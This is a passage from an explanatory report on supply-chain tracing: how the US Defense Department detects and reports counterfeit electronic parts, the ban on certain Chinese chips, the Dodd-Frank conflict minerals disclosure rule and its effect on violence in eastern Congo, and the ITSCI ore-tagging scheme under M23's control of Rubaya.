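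A laboratory report can therefore replace a missing history. This is reasonable as long as the department mainly wants to know whether a part is genuine. But parts without a history are the most likely to be fake, and a fake will be accepted if the laboratory fails to detect it.

### Who pays for the replacement

DoD reimburses contractors for their allowable costs under many of its contracts. Section 818 at first made the costs of counterfeit parts and any resulting repairs unallowable, even if the contractor had bought carefully and reported the problem at once.

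Congress has since softened the rule twice. Under the current version, *Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts*, a contractor can recover these costs if it meets all of the following conditions:

- DoD has reviewed and approved the contractor's system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits.
- The government supplied the parts, or the contractor bought them in accordance with clause 7008.
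- The contractor learned of the problem through testing, a GIDEP alert or some other means, and sent written notice to the contracting officer and GIDEP within 60 days.

When GAO described the exception in February 2016, it covered only government-supplied parts. DoD added the notice to GIDEP later that year, with exemptions for some foreign companies and for parts under criminal investigation. A contractor therefore now has a financial reason to report, at least if it has an approved system. Under these rules, the contractor for the THAAD mission computers could have billed the government for the repair only if it had met every condition.

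If a contractor orders a part from the government's own stock and it turns out to be counterfeit, the government replaces it for free and considers extending the delivery deadline. The contractor still has to follow the sourcing and tracing rules for parts from this stock, but it can charge the government for testing them.

### From a suspect chip to a warning

Suppose an inspector at a large defence contractor unpacks 200 memory chips from an independent distributor and sees sanding scratches under the coating. *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), or clause 7007, requires the contractor to quarantine the chips. The contractor may not return them for a refund unless they prove authentic, because the distributor could resell them.

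The contractor then has to decide whether it has enough evidence to report. The clause defines a suspect part as one where "credible evidence", which can be a visual inspection, gives reasonable doubt that the part is authentic. Organisations differ in how much evidence they require. One contractor told GAO that it reports as soon as it has any indication of a counterfeit. Another runs laboratory tests first, and can usually finish them within the 60 days allowed. The Navy's laboratory at Crane, Indiana, gives each finding points, weighted by how reliable that kind of evidence is, and reports a part once its score passes a threshold. The process takes between a week and a month.

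Next, the contractor notifies its contracting officer and files a report with GIDEP, whose staff review every report individually. Other contractors under the clause must have a process for screening GIDEP reports, so they download this one and compare it with their own purchases. A company that bought the same chip from the same distributor can remove it from stock before soldering it into a radar.

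The supplier's name is very useful because a company may have thousands of chips with the same part number from good sources. Yet 230 of the 526 reports GAO examined did not name a supplier. Others may name only the last seller. In 2012 the Air Force did not file a GIDEP report on a subcontractor that the government had barred from federal contracts for supplying counterfeit electronics. The Air Force's prime contractor reported some of the parts but named only the distributor that had sold them, so the report would not have helped a company that bought the subcontractor's parts through another distributor.

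If DLA had found the same 200 chips, the warning would have been much slower. DLA officials told GAO that they first reported such parts as "nonconforming", in an entry that only government users could read. They also referred the case for criminal investigation, and DLA labelled the parts counterfeit only after the investigation confirmed it, which could take five to seven years. Some defence officials defended the delay, saying that an early report could tip off a suspect. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates such cases, agreed that this can happen but said it was uncommon, and that warning people takes priority when a part threatens health or safety.

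### What the database contained

GAO obtained the whole GIDEP database for fiscal years 2011 to 2015 (a federal fiscal year starts in October) and counted the reports of suspected counterfeits:

| Who reported | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test laboratories | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent distributors | 152 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Equipment manufacturers | 27 | 76 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
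| Other companies | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Government agencies | 2 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 261 | 126 | 52 | 44 | 43 |

DoD made reporting compulsory for its agencies in 2013 and for contractors in 2014, but there were far fewer reports in the compulsory years than when reporting was voluntary.

The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed no reports of counterfeit parts in five years. Their officials said they left reporting to contractors because contractors know best where a part came from. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) filed nine, although it provides about 90 per cent of the military's repair parts. Nobody at department level was checking, and a senior official responsible for counterfeit policy did not know how little DLA was reporting.

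GAO found some of the missing reports in PDREP, a database that the Navy manages and several defence agencies use to record quality problems. Between October 2010 and August 2015, defence staff labelled 268 PDREP entries as suspect counterfeits, but only 10 of these had clearly reached GIDEP. DLA was responsible for deciding what to do about 148 of the 268, and it had submitted only one of the GIDEP reports that GAO could match. Some suspicions turn out to be wrong within days, so negligence doesn't explain the whole gap. But in one case DLA coded a part as a suspect counterfeit, its laboratory failed the part on appearance and dimensions, and DLA still did not report it to GIDEP as suspect. One DLA official who had been trained on the duty to report suspect parts told GAO that GIDEP should contain only confirmed counterfeits.

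Companies also could not read much of what the government did report. Agencies restricted 29 of their 43 reports to government users, even though industry accounted for 96 per cent of all downloads of counterfeit reports. DoD had no guidance on when to restrict a report.

GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) recommended that DoD oversee its agencies' reporting, standardise the evidence they need to report a part, write guidance on restricting access to reports, and tell contractors more clearly how it would judge their detection systems. The report's status page now lists all four recommendations as implemented. The agency that oversees defence contracts addressed the last one by improving its guidance for contractors in December 2016. DoD addressed the other three in an instruction issued in August 2022, which it had originally planned for fiscal 2017.

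"Implemented" here means that DoD has written the rules. For example, GAO had suggested tiered reports of evidence showing how far an investigation had got, but the 2022 instruction gives general guidance and refers staff to other standards for deciding when a part is suspect. The existence of written rules does not establish that DLA now reports more of what it finds.

### Whether fewer reports mean fewer fakes

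Agencies and contractors told GAO that the decline was partly due to their becoming stricter about which independent distributors they used, so they came across fewer counterfeits. This is plausible, but the breakdown of who reported suggests that it explains little of the decline.

Between 2011 and 2015, the annual number of reports fell by 218, with test laboratories and independent distributors accounting for 210 of the drop. GIDEP had held an amnesty in late 2010, at the start of fiscal 2011, during which companies could file reports without naming the supplier. DoD officials said the amnesty temporarily increased reporting, mostly by distributors that filed few reports afterwards. Equipment manufacturers, which should have benefited from more careful buying, filed 27 reports in 2011 and 24 in 2015. They filed 76 in 2012, which fits what officials told GAO, that congressional attention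 had prompted contractors to search their existing stock.

A few companies also filed a large share of the reports. Three distributors and two manufacturers filed 225 of the 526, and one manufacturer filed 30 about a single distributor within seven months. With so few companies filing so many reports, a new quality manager at one of them could change the national total.

ERAI, a company that investigates problems in the electronics supply chain, runs a private database of reports for paying members, most of them independent brokers. It received over 4,000 reports of suspect parts from 2011 to 2015, more than seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI and agency officials attributed the higher number largely to ERAI's policy of keeping the source of each report anonymous. GAO did not check ERAI's data, and some of the difference reflects a larger market, because ERAI covers commercial as well as military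 suppliers. Still, an ERAI official said that both sectors often buy from the same pool of suppliers, so many of the warnings missing from GIDEP would probably have been useful to defence buyers.

To find out whether counterfeits were becoming rarer, DoD would need a measure that didn't depend on people choosing to report. DLA had the beginnings of one in its test centres, which ran about 13,000 tests a year, some on random samples of stock. Between fiscal 2011 and March 2015 they completed 8,925 tests on electronic parts, but DLA did not record which failures were suspected counterfeits. Congress could have learned more about the number of fakes from regular random tests, with the failures properly classified, than it did from the GIDEP totals.

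### Why a company may keep quiet

A contractor that reports a chip as counterfeit is effectively accusing its supplier of selling fakes. If the chip turns out to be genuine, the supplier may sue for lost business, and even a correct report can damage a relationship the contractor needs. The report mostly benefits other buyers, some of them competitors. ERAI's *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* notes that fear of lawsuits was keeping contractors from reporting to GIDEP before Section 818.

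Congress tried to remove this fear with Section 818, which protects a defence contractor from civil liability for filing a required report if it made a reasonable effort to establish that the part was counterfeit or suspect. The contractors GAO interviewed disagreed about whether this was enough. A supplier can still sue and argue that the effort wasn't reasonable, though the contractor may well win. This gives a cautious company a reason to run another round of tests before reporting, while other buyers go on installing the parts.

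The other remedy is confidentiality, and its usefulness depends on whose name the database hides. The 2010 amnesty hid the supplier's name, which produced more reports but made them hard to use. Contractors suggested hiding the reporter's name instead, or having the government file the report for them. Buyers would then still learn which suppliers to avoid. But a supplier would have trouble answering an anonymous accusation, and a rival might invent one, so somebody would have to check the reports before publishing them.

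Companies that build equipment for space went further and set up a private system with GIDEP for sharing early reports based on limited evidence. They accept more false alarms because a bad part is much riskier in space. Some defence officials favoured a similar system for everyone, in which preliminary reports would be marked as such and updated later.

### The 2019 rule for the whole government

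The Federal Register's *Reporting of Nonconforming Items to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program* (2019) extended the duty to report beyond defence. The duty covers counterfeit and suspect parts and certain major or critical defects, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. According to Centre Law Group's *FAR "Fake" News! FAR Amended to Require Reporting of Counterfeit Items*, contractors under the rule must screen GIDEP, file reports, notify the contracting officer and keep a suspect item until the officer decides what to do with it.

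The government proposed the rule in 2014 and narrowed it considerably before finalising it. GAO had reported concerns that a surge of reports would overwhelm GIDEP's staff and its ageing software. The final version exempts commercial items, including off-the-shelf ones, according to Passive Components Blog. Besides defence electronics, it mainly covers critical items and supplies that need higher-level quality standards. These exemptions keep trivial defects out of the database, but they also exclude a lot of ordinary electronics.

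The rule also leaves contractors outside defence open to liability for their reports, as Frank Murray, a lawyer on the American Bar Association's task force on counterfeit parts, pointed out in *Contractors Exposed to Civil Suits Under New Reporting Rule* (2019). A company that supplies only civilian agencies may have to report a fake, but it lacks the immunity that defence contractors have.

### What the rules ask of small suppliers

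Clause 7007 applies directly only to contractors that fall under the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which in 2016 generally meant those with at least $50 million in government contracts. These contractors must pass its requirements on to subcontractors of any size. DoD leaves the clause out of contracts it reserves for small businesses. Clause 7008, which covers where contractors buy parts, has no such exemptions.

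As a result, a small dealer that sells to Boeing must run a system for detecting counterfeits, but oddly it may have no such duty under clause 7007 when it sells directly to DLA. Most of DLA's contractors are too small for the clause to cover, although DLA requires companies on its special supplier lists to report to GIDEP. Two contractors told GAO that the risk of counterfeits comes largely from suppliers that the accounting standards don't apply to. The database supports this, since 88 per cent of the suppliers named in it were independent distributors.

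GAO gives no figure for the cost of compliance, but a detection system has to cover 12 areas, including staff training, testing, tracing, quarantine and the control of obsolete parts. Four of the seven contractors GAO interviewed had met resistance from subcontractors who thought the clause did not apply to them. Contractors also could not tell what would satisfy DoD. One wanted to use outside laboratories but hesitated to pay for them without knowing whether DoD would accept their results. The Missile Defense Agency gave its contractors a more detailed checklist, which suggests that DoD could have reduced this uncertainty without relaxing the rules.

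Some contractors warned that commercial suppliers they considered low-risk might stop selling to the government, because these sales bring in too little revenue to justify the paperwork. DLA had already run into this problem with DNA marking.

### Section 5949 and Chinese chips

The latest demand for proof of origin is meant to exclude chips from certain manufacturers, not counterfeits. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their affiliates, and the government can add other companies it finds to have ties to certain foreign governments.

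Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the council responsible for federal purchasing rules proposed a regulation on 17 February 2026 to ban purchases of certain semiconductor products, and took comments until 20 April. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, so as of December 2026 suppliers have about a year to find out whose chips are in their products. Some may need longer because, as *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* notes, they may have to redesign products to replace the forbidden chips.

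The proposal is much broader than the 2019 reporting rule. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, it would apply to off-the-shelf goods and even the smallest purchases, so it would affect nearly every federal contract involving electronics. A company could still sell to the government with CXMT memory in its office computers, because the proposal has no blanket ban on contractors' own use of the chips.

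A contractor used to Section 818 can no longer rely much on testing as a substitute for records. A memory chip from CXMT can be new, correctly labelled and in perfect working order, and so pass every test for counterfeits. A laboratory might identify the manufacturer by opening the package, but it would be impractical to do that for every chip in every printer the government buys. The contractor therefore has to ask its supplier, which has to ask its own supplier, and so on back to a factory that may be several companies away.

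## The American rule that companies disclose where their minerals come from

American companies had been passing such questions up their supply chains for years before Congress banned the Chinese chips. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the banking crisis, requires companies to disclose whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first disclosures in 2014.

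Section 1502 allows companies to buy Congolese minerals but requires them to publish what they know about where their minerals come from. Congress hoped that customers and investors would then press companies to buy more carefully, and that armed groups would earn less as a result. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of 18 GAO reports on the subject, covers both the disclosures and the fighting.

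### What a company has to do

The rule applies to companies, including small and foreign ones, that file regular reports with the SEC, generally because they offer shares to the public. Such a company must file a disclosure if it makes a product, or hires someone else to make it, and at least one of the four metals is necessary to the product's functioning or production. A privately owned competitor selling the same product does not have to file one.

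The company then works through up to three steps:

1. It conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metals may have come from Congo or one of the nine countries that bordered it in 2012. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method. A company can satisfy the rule by obtaining reasonably reliable statements that identify the facilities that processed the metals and show that the ore came from elsewhere or that the metal was recycled.
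2. If it has reason to believe that the metals may have come from those countries, and may not be scrap, it carries out due diligence. It has to investigate their source and chain of custody, and whether armed groups benefited, using a recognised framework. Nearly all companies use the OECD's.
3. If it still has reason to believe this afterwards, it writes a conflict minerals report on what it did and found.

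The company files the results on Form SD each year and posts them on its website. The rule also provides for an independent audit of the report, but the auditor assesses only whether the company's due diligence follows the framework and whether the company did what it describes. A company could therefore pass the audit without learning where its tin came from.

### A drill maker asks its suppliers

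A company that makes cordless drills might use tungsten in the drill bits, tin in the solder, gold on the connectors and tantalum in the capacitors, which store energy on the control board. It might buy the boards ready-made and never have dealt with a smelter.

The company sends its direct suppliers a standard questionnaire, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, asking which of the metals they use and which smelters processed them. GAO estimates that 95 per cent of companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and 93 per cent of those used this template. The board maker doesn't know which smelters processed the tantalum, because it only buys capacitors, so it forwards the questionnaire to the capacitor maker. The capacitor maker asks the firm that sells it tantalum powder, and that firm asks its smelters. The answers then pass back along the chain, with each company merging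 its suppliers' lists into its own.

Among companies that ran a survey in 2023, 42 per cent reported that some suppliers had not responded. A distributor, for example, may refuse to fill in the form, saying that it doesn't manufacture anything. Other suppliers give incomplete or inaccurate answers, a problem that 43 per cent of companies reported. Small error rates add up over a long chain. If each of five companies in a row answered fully and correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five answers would be complete and correct only 59 per cent of the time.

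Accurate answers can also be too broad to be useful. The capacitor maker may reply for its entire catalogue and name 40 smelters, although the tantalum in this drill came from one or two of them. The board maker then adds the lists from its other suppliers, and the drill maker ends up with a long list of smelters that might have processed the minerals in its product. Two-thirds of companies told the SEC that they had trouble with complex supply chains or with getting information about specific products.

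Next, the drill maker checks the names against a list of smelters that have passed an industry audit. It can learn something about how carefully a smelter buys, but often not where the minerals come from. Smelters consider their sources commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category, or a combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover. The drill maker may learn only that its tantalum probably went through an audited smelter and that some audited smelters buy from Congo, so it reports that it could not determine the origin.

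The drill maker can threaten to stop buying from the board maker, but it doesn't buy from the smelter, so it has no orders to withdraw. Company representatives told GAO that only the largest companies have enough purchasing power to insist, and that removing a supplier several steps up the supply chain is slow and difficult.

### What the filings show

GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023. It estimated that 62 per cent of the companies that performed due diligence could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. In the table, the earlier figure of 49 per cent comes from the 2024 report, and the other earlier figures come from GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) and *Conflict Minerals* (2023).

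| Year of filing | Reached a preliminary conclusion from the inquiry (share of all filers) | Could not determine the source after due diligence (share of those that performed it) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 63% | 62% |

The two columns are shares of different groups. In the 2023 results, the 63 per cent is a share of all companies, while the 62 per cent is a share of those that performed due diligence. That second group was 94 per cent of filers and included many whose inquiry had led nowhere. In a sample of 100 companies, roughly 58 did due diligence and could not determine the source, 31 concluded that their minerals may have come from the region, and 5 gave no clear answer. In one place, GAO's web page on the 2022 filings gives 51 per cent as the share of companies whose minerals may have come from the region. The table in the 2024 report puts that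 share at 35 per cent, and 51 per cent is the total for all preliminary conclusions.

Each estimate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the right-hand column shows no clear trend. The rise from 49 to 63 per cent is statistically significant. It came about because more filers concluded that their minerals *may* have come from the region (47 per cent, up from 29). This is modest progress, since a company that says its minerals may have come from one of ten countries is still far from identifying the mine.

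Companies have even more trouble finding out whether they helped to finance an armed group. In 2015, about 97 per cent of those that performed due diligence could not determine whether they had. In 2023, 15 per cent said that they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. Few companies are likely to report the opposite, because one that found an armed group in its supply chain would have a strong reason to change suppliers before filing.

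### The court ruling and the relief from enforcement

The original rule made companies describe some products as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby group, challenged the rule in court. In April 2014, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but found that requiring this description violated the First Amendment. The amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, although the government can generally require them to disclose plain facts. The majority thought the description went beyond stating a fact, because it made a company tell its customers that its products were morally tainted by a distant war.

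The ruling left the inquiry and the due diligence in place. But SEC staff then announced that companies would not have to label their products, and would need an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample made that claim, and only seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

The Commerce Department was supposed to assess how accurate these audits were and report by January 2013. It had not done so by July 2016, when its officials told GAO they lacked the expertise. Commerce reviewed the 19 audits that companies filed in 2016, but later stopped, saying it would wait for the SEC to revise the rule. As of February 2026, it had taken no further action.

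In April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported only on their country-of-origin inquiry. This effectively made due diligence optional, but the statement does not bind the commission, which could still act against a company that skipped it.

The number of companies filing fell every year from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising by 12 in 2023. SEC officials pointed to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. People in the industry told GAO that some companies also thought they were unlikely to be punished for not filing. Yet the share of filers that reported performing due diligence rose from 79 per cent in 2015 to 94 per cent in 2023, six years after SEC staff had stopped insisting on it. The share may have risen partly because the least willing companies had stopped filing. But one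 industry source told GAO that companies continued because of market pressure and the fear of losing business, so customers seem to have kept the practice going.

### What it costs, and the campaign to end it

When the SEC adopted the rule in 2012, it expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. The National Association of Manufacturers had estimated in 2011 that the initial cost would be $9.4 billion to $16 billion.

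The later figure that opponents quote most is much lower. In a letter to President Trump, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote that companies had spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. Their source is a newspaper article from August 2015, so the figure leaves out the following decade. If it refers to a single year's filings, it comes to about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. It is unclear from the letter whether the figure includes the time suppliers spent answering questionnaires, which could be considerable. NAM also cites a large member company that reported spending $2 million a year and employing the equivalent of up to 4.5 people on due diligence, but this is a single example chosen by a lobby group.

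On this evidence, the initial cost was probably well below both forecasts. It was still a lot to pay for disclosures in which most companies could not name the source of their minerals.

The rule remained in force in 2026, with disclosures due on 1 June. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports no notable regulatory change since the 2017 statement. One of two efforts by opponents to end the rule was a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 7085* (2026), which would repeal the disclosure requirement. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026), the Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January and sent it to the full House in March. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

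The other way is for the president to act alone. NAM asked the State Department to consider this, as did the committee's chairman, French Hill, and vice chairman, Bill Huizenga, in their letter of 2 June. They argue that the rule has driven American companies out of a region where China already dominates mining, and that recent peace agreements between Congo and Rwanda may provide a basis for terminating it. But the act allows termination only once armed groups are no longer directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. That would be hard to claim, because UN investigators reported in June 2024 that the rebel group M23 and others still controlled the trade in part of North Kivu province. As a fallback, Hill and Huizenga ask the president to revise or waive the requirements, which is easier because he can do so by finding that it serves national security.

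### Violence after the law

Battles in eastern Congo became far more common after Congress passed the act. GAO lists 66 in 2010, an unusually quiet year, and 1,237 in 2022. These totals are weak evidence about the law's effect, because much else changed over those years. Two especially violent groups emerged or grew stronger from about 2017, and M23, which Rwanda supports, resumed fighting in late 2021.

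GAO therefore compared places that the law was likely to affect with places that it was not. It counted a territory as affected if it was in one of the three provinces where Congo's president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, or if it contained a mine in a conflict zone on a 2011 State Department map. Stripped of its adjustments, the comparison is:

effect = (change in violence in affected territories) − (change in violence in other territories)

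The full regression used monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022. It adjusted for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in the same month, and local conditions such as mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence nearby. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced the likelihood or number of violent events.

It did find that violence had spread to affected territories with small gold mines. In the average such territory, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than before the act. Territories with mines for the other three minerals, often called the 3T minerals, showed no such spread. Violence there generally did not fall either, except in the territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines.

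GAO needed a different method for Congo's neighbours, because the rule covers each of them as a whole and leaves no unaffected territories for comparison. It used a *synthetic control*, which combines data on other countries to estimate how much violence each of eight neighbours would have had without the rule. It then compared the gaps between actual and estimated violence in those neighbours with the gaps it got for other poor countries, where the rule doesn't apply. The gaps were similar, so the rule probably had no effect. The main analysis stops in August 2015 because the estimates become less reliable with time, but extending it to 2022 gave a similar result.

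The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and raised concerns about its methods. GAO made some adjustments, which did not materially change the results. SEC officials also said that they had never evaluated the rule's effect on peace, because their job was to write and administer the rule.

GAO's regression can't easily separate the effect of the American disclosure rule from that of a six-month Congolese mining ban. GAO measures the effect from July 2010, when the act became law, because companies and governments began to react before there was a rule. Congo's president imposed the ban two months later, in some of the same territories that GAO counts as affected. Armed groups were also already active around mines in the affected territories, so these places might have become more violent anyway. GAO's adjustments for past violence reduce this problem but may not remove it.

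Other researchers reached broadly similar conclusions, and GAO summarises their work:

- Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) looked at the years before 2013. They found that the act made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians, and suggest that groups displaced from the mines were replacing lost income.
- Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) found that the act increased fighting, looting and attacks on civilians where the number of gold mines was about average.
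- Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016. He also found 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers at the 3T mines in his data, and suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

In Parker and Vadheim's account, armed groups turn to looting because they have lost revenue, which means that the law did hurt them financially, though with terrible side effects. In Bloem's account, the miners lose their income and the militias gain recruits. Both explanations could be true.

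These studies aren't fully independent, because they examine the same conflict and GAO followed earlier researchers in deciding which territories to count as affected. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) studied what happened once companies began filing in 2014 and found a different pattern for 3T mines. Conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of them, but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. The results for gold are bad in all of these studies. One possible reading is that mine closures and departing buyers did much of the damage around 3T mines early on, while the disclosures themselves did some good there.

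### Why armed groups moved to gold

Gold is easier to hide and harder to trace than the 3T minerals. A smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket, and anyone can melt it and mix it with gold from elsewhere. Traders sell the 3T minerals with some of the surrounding rock, which can help identify their origin. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American rule doesn't apply. An armed group that had trouble selling tin ore could therefore take over a gold mine and sell to buyers who didn't have to fill in a questionnaire.

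Taxes make smuggling even more attractive. IMPACT, a non-governmental organisation, estimated in 2021 that exporting gold legally from small Congolese mines cost 12 or 19 per cent of its value, depending on the province. Smugglers instead take much of the gold through Burundi, Rwanda or Uganda, usually to Dubai, where traders can sell it into the legal market.

The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023. It found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55 per cent of the small gold mines and 35 per cent of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. This is what one would expect if armed groups had shifted towards gold, the hardest of these minerals to trace, but figures from one period can't prove that they did.

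### Tracing minerals and bringing peace

Critics of the rule tend to conflate its failure to produce informative filings with its failure to reduce violence. In their letter, Hill and Huizenga quote the law professor Jeff Schwartz, who argued in 2016 that the filings contain too little information for the law to work. They then write that GAO "has reached similar findings", but the finding they quote is that the rule has not reduced violence. GAO separately found, on different evidence, that most companies cannot trace their minerals. Even if companies could trace them, violence in Congo might not fall.

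The experts GAO interviewed did not expect the rule alone to reduce violence much. Minerals help armed groups keep fighting but are not the main reason they fight, and the groups have other sources of money. M23, for example, made an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing into Uganda. Congolese soldiers also extort money from miners, and they interfere in mining more often than any other armed force.

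The rule could harm honest miners even when tracing failed, because a buyer who can't tell tin that funds militias from tin that doesn't can avoid the whole region. Rwanda's mining minister complained to Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one, and NAM says that many companies and smelters stayed away. Not all of them did, since nearly half of the companies that filed in 2023 thought their minerals may have come from the region.

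The rule did bring some gains in transparency. Industry representatives told GAO that it had made companies learn about supply chains they had ignored and given them a reason to demand better conduct from smelters. One company reported dropping every smelter that did not meet an audit standard. Some companies now investigate minerals that the law doesn't cover, and 42 of the 2023 filers described their due diligence on cobalt.

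Some evidence also points to change at the mines. In 2017, the State Department reported that reforms resulting from the rule had reduced armed groups' presence and overall crime around 3T mines, though conflict around gold mines had not decreased. A 2020 study compared mining communities with and without industry schemes to trace minerals from the mine. Households in areas with a scheme reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and saw more of the state's mining officials, but did not report feeling safer.

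## Numbered tags on bags of ore in Congo and Rwanda

American companies send their questionnaires up the supply chain from the finished product, while other schemes start at the mine and tag the ore. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) is the biggest of these schemes in Central Africa, at least for tantalum ore, according to Fastmarkets' *Tantalite market should back Central African producers*. It began in 2010 and covers the 3T minerals in Congo and Rwanda. It has faced a severe test since April 2024, when M23 captured the mines around the Congolese town of Rubaya. These mines produce about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum, in an ore called coltan.

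### From the mine to the smelter

ITSCI works much like the imaginary ledger for bag 4417. In Rwanda, a bag of coltan goes through these steps:

1. At the mine, an official from the Rwanda Mines, Petroleum and Gas Board (RMB), a state agency, tags the bag and enters it in a logbook.
2. A trader or processor buys several bags, cleans the ore and combines it. An official writes down the old tag numbers and closes each new bag with a second tag, so that the logbook connects it to the mines.
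3. An exporter in Kigali, the capital, assembles a shipment, usually has a laboratory measure its tantalum content, and sends it by road to a port in Tanzania or Kenya.
4. A smelter, most often in China, receives the ore with its tag numbers and extracts the tantalum.

The official is supposed to apply the tags because the miner, trader and exporter all make money from the ore. ITSCI's own staff visit mines, check the records and publish summaries of the problems, or "incidents", they find.

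Exporters pay ITSCI a levy on each tonne, but they can recover the money by paying traders less, and traders can in turn pay miners less. Miners can't easily refuse, because Rwandan law requires minerals to be traced before export. *Aligning upstream and downstream agendas* (Merket, Elnour and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German aid agency GIZ, found that the benefits of mineral tracing often go to companies near the consumer instead.

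Tags are valuable to smugglers because a tagged bag of ore can be sold on the world market. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) gives a price of $180 per kilogram of tantalum oxide in November 2025. At that price, a 50-kilogram bag of ore that is 30 per cent tantalum oxide is worth $2,700.

### Comparing the tags with the mine

ITSCI checks whether a mine could plausibly have produced all the ore that leaves under its name. Suppose 30 miners each dig about a kilogram of coltan a day. In 12 working days they would fill about seven 50-kilogram bags, so if the mine tagged 20 bags in that time, some of the ore probably came from elsewhere.

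But if the miners filled only three bags in a bad fortnight, somebody could put the other four tags on smuggled ore and the total would still look right. The check limits how much ore a smuggler can launder through one mine, but it doesn't detect laundering below that limit. The limit also can't be very tight, because output varies. A region's exports often rise or fall by 20 to 30 per cent in a year (ITSCI, 2025).

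The check does catch some problems. ITSCI's staff found implausible amounts of minerals in one supplier's depot and more coltan than expected in batches of mixed ore from five suppliers. At four mines, reported production did not match the activity they saw. ITSCI grades incidents by seriousness, and a buyer may have to stop buying after one at the highest level.

### Rubaya under M23

M23 took control of the main roads around Rubaya in late 2023, and ITSCI stopped tagging there that December. M23 captured the mines in April 2024. Rubaya is an unusually clear test of the tagging system because no ore from those mines since then should have an ITSCI tag, so any that does has been laundered.

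The best evidence that it does comes from *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) by Global Witness, a London-based campaign group that has criticised ITSCI for years. One trader told its researchers that coltan traders pay M23 $4 a kilogram and the Rwandan government another $3. Traders have to show M23's receipt at roadblocks and at the border, so M23 has its own chain of custody, with armed inspectors, and it seems to work well.

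The UN Group of Experts, which monitors sanctions on Congo for the Security Council, estimated that M23 makes $800,000 a month from taxing the production and trade of coltan. The head of the UN mission in Congo had earlier put the figure at $300,000, MyJoyOnline reported. If traders paid $4 per kilogram on 120,000 kilograms a month, M23 would receive $480,000. To reach $800,000, it would also have to collect substantial taxes on mining or tax a larger volume of ore.

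The 120,000 kilograms is a UN experts' estimate, reported by Global Witness, that smugglers took "over 120 tonnes" of coltan from Rubaya to Rwanda each month between May and October 2024. That would be at least 720 tonnes in six months. But Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025), based on the same UN report, gives a total of "at least 150 metric tons" for 2024. The Panzi Foundation says instead that M23 controlled the trade and transport of 120 tonnes a month. The experts may have estimated a large flow and documented only part of it, but it would be unwise to treat 120 tonnes as a measurement.

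The flow of smuggled ore into Rwanda probably grew in 2025, after M23 captured the border city of Goma. According to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*, UN experts counted 195 tons of smuggled minerals crossing the border in the last week of March. In a report published in July 2025, they found that smuggling to Rwanda, and the mixing of smuggled ore with Rwandan ore, had reached "unprecedented levels".

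On 28 January 2026, a landslide and mine collapse at Rubaya killed more than 200 people and interrupted the supply of ore. Argus Media (2026) reported that prices in Rwanda then spiked, which is hard to explain unless buyers there had been relying on ore from Rubaya. The spike doesn't show that the ore had tags, because buyers of untagged ore would also have had to look for a replacement and would have bid up the price of other ore. The tantalum industry's association, T.I.C., which helped to oversee ITSCI, expected only a limited effect on audited supply chains. T.I.C.'s *The Presidents alignment statement* says that internationally certified companies had already largely left the area.

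### Traders describe how the ore gets its tags

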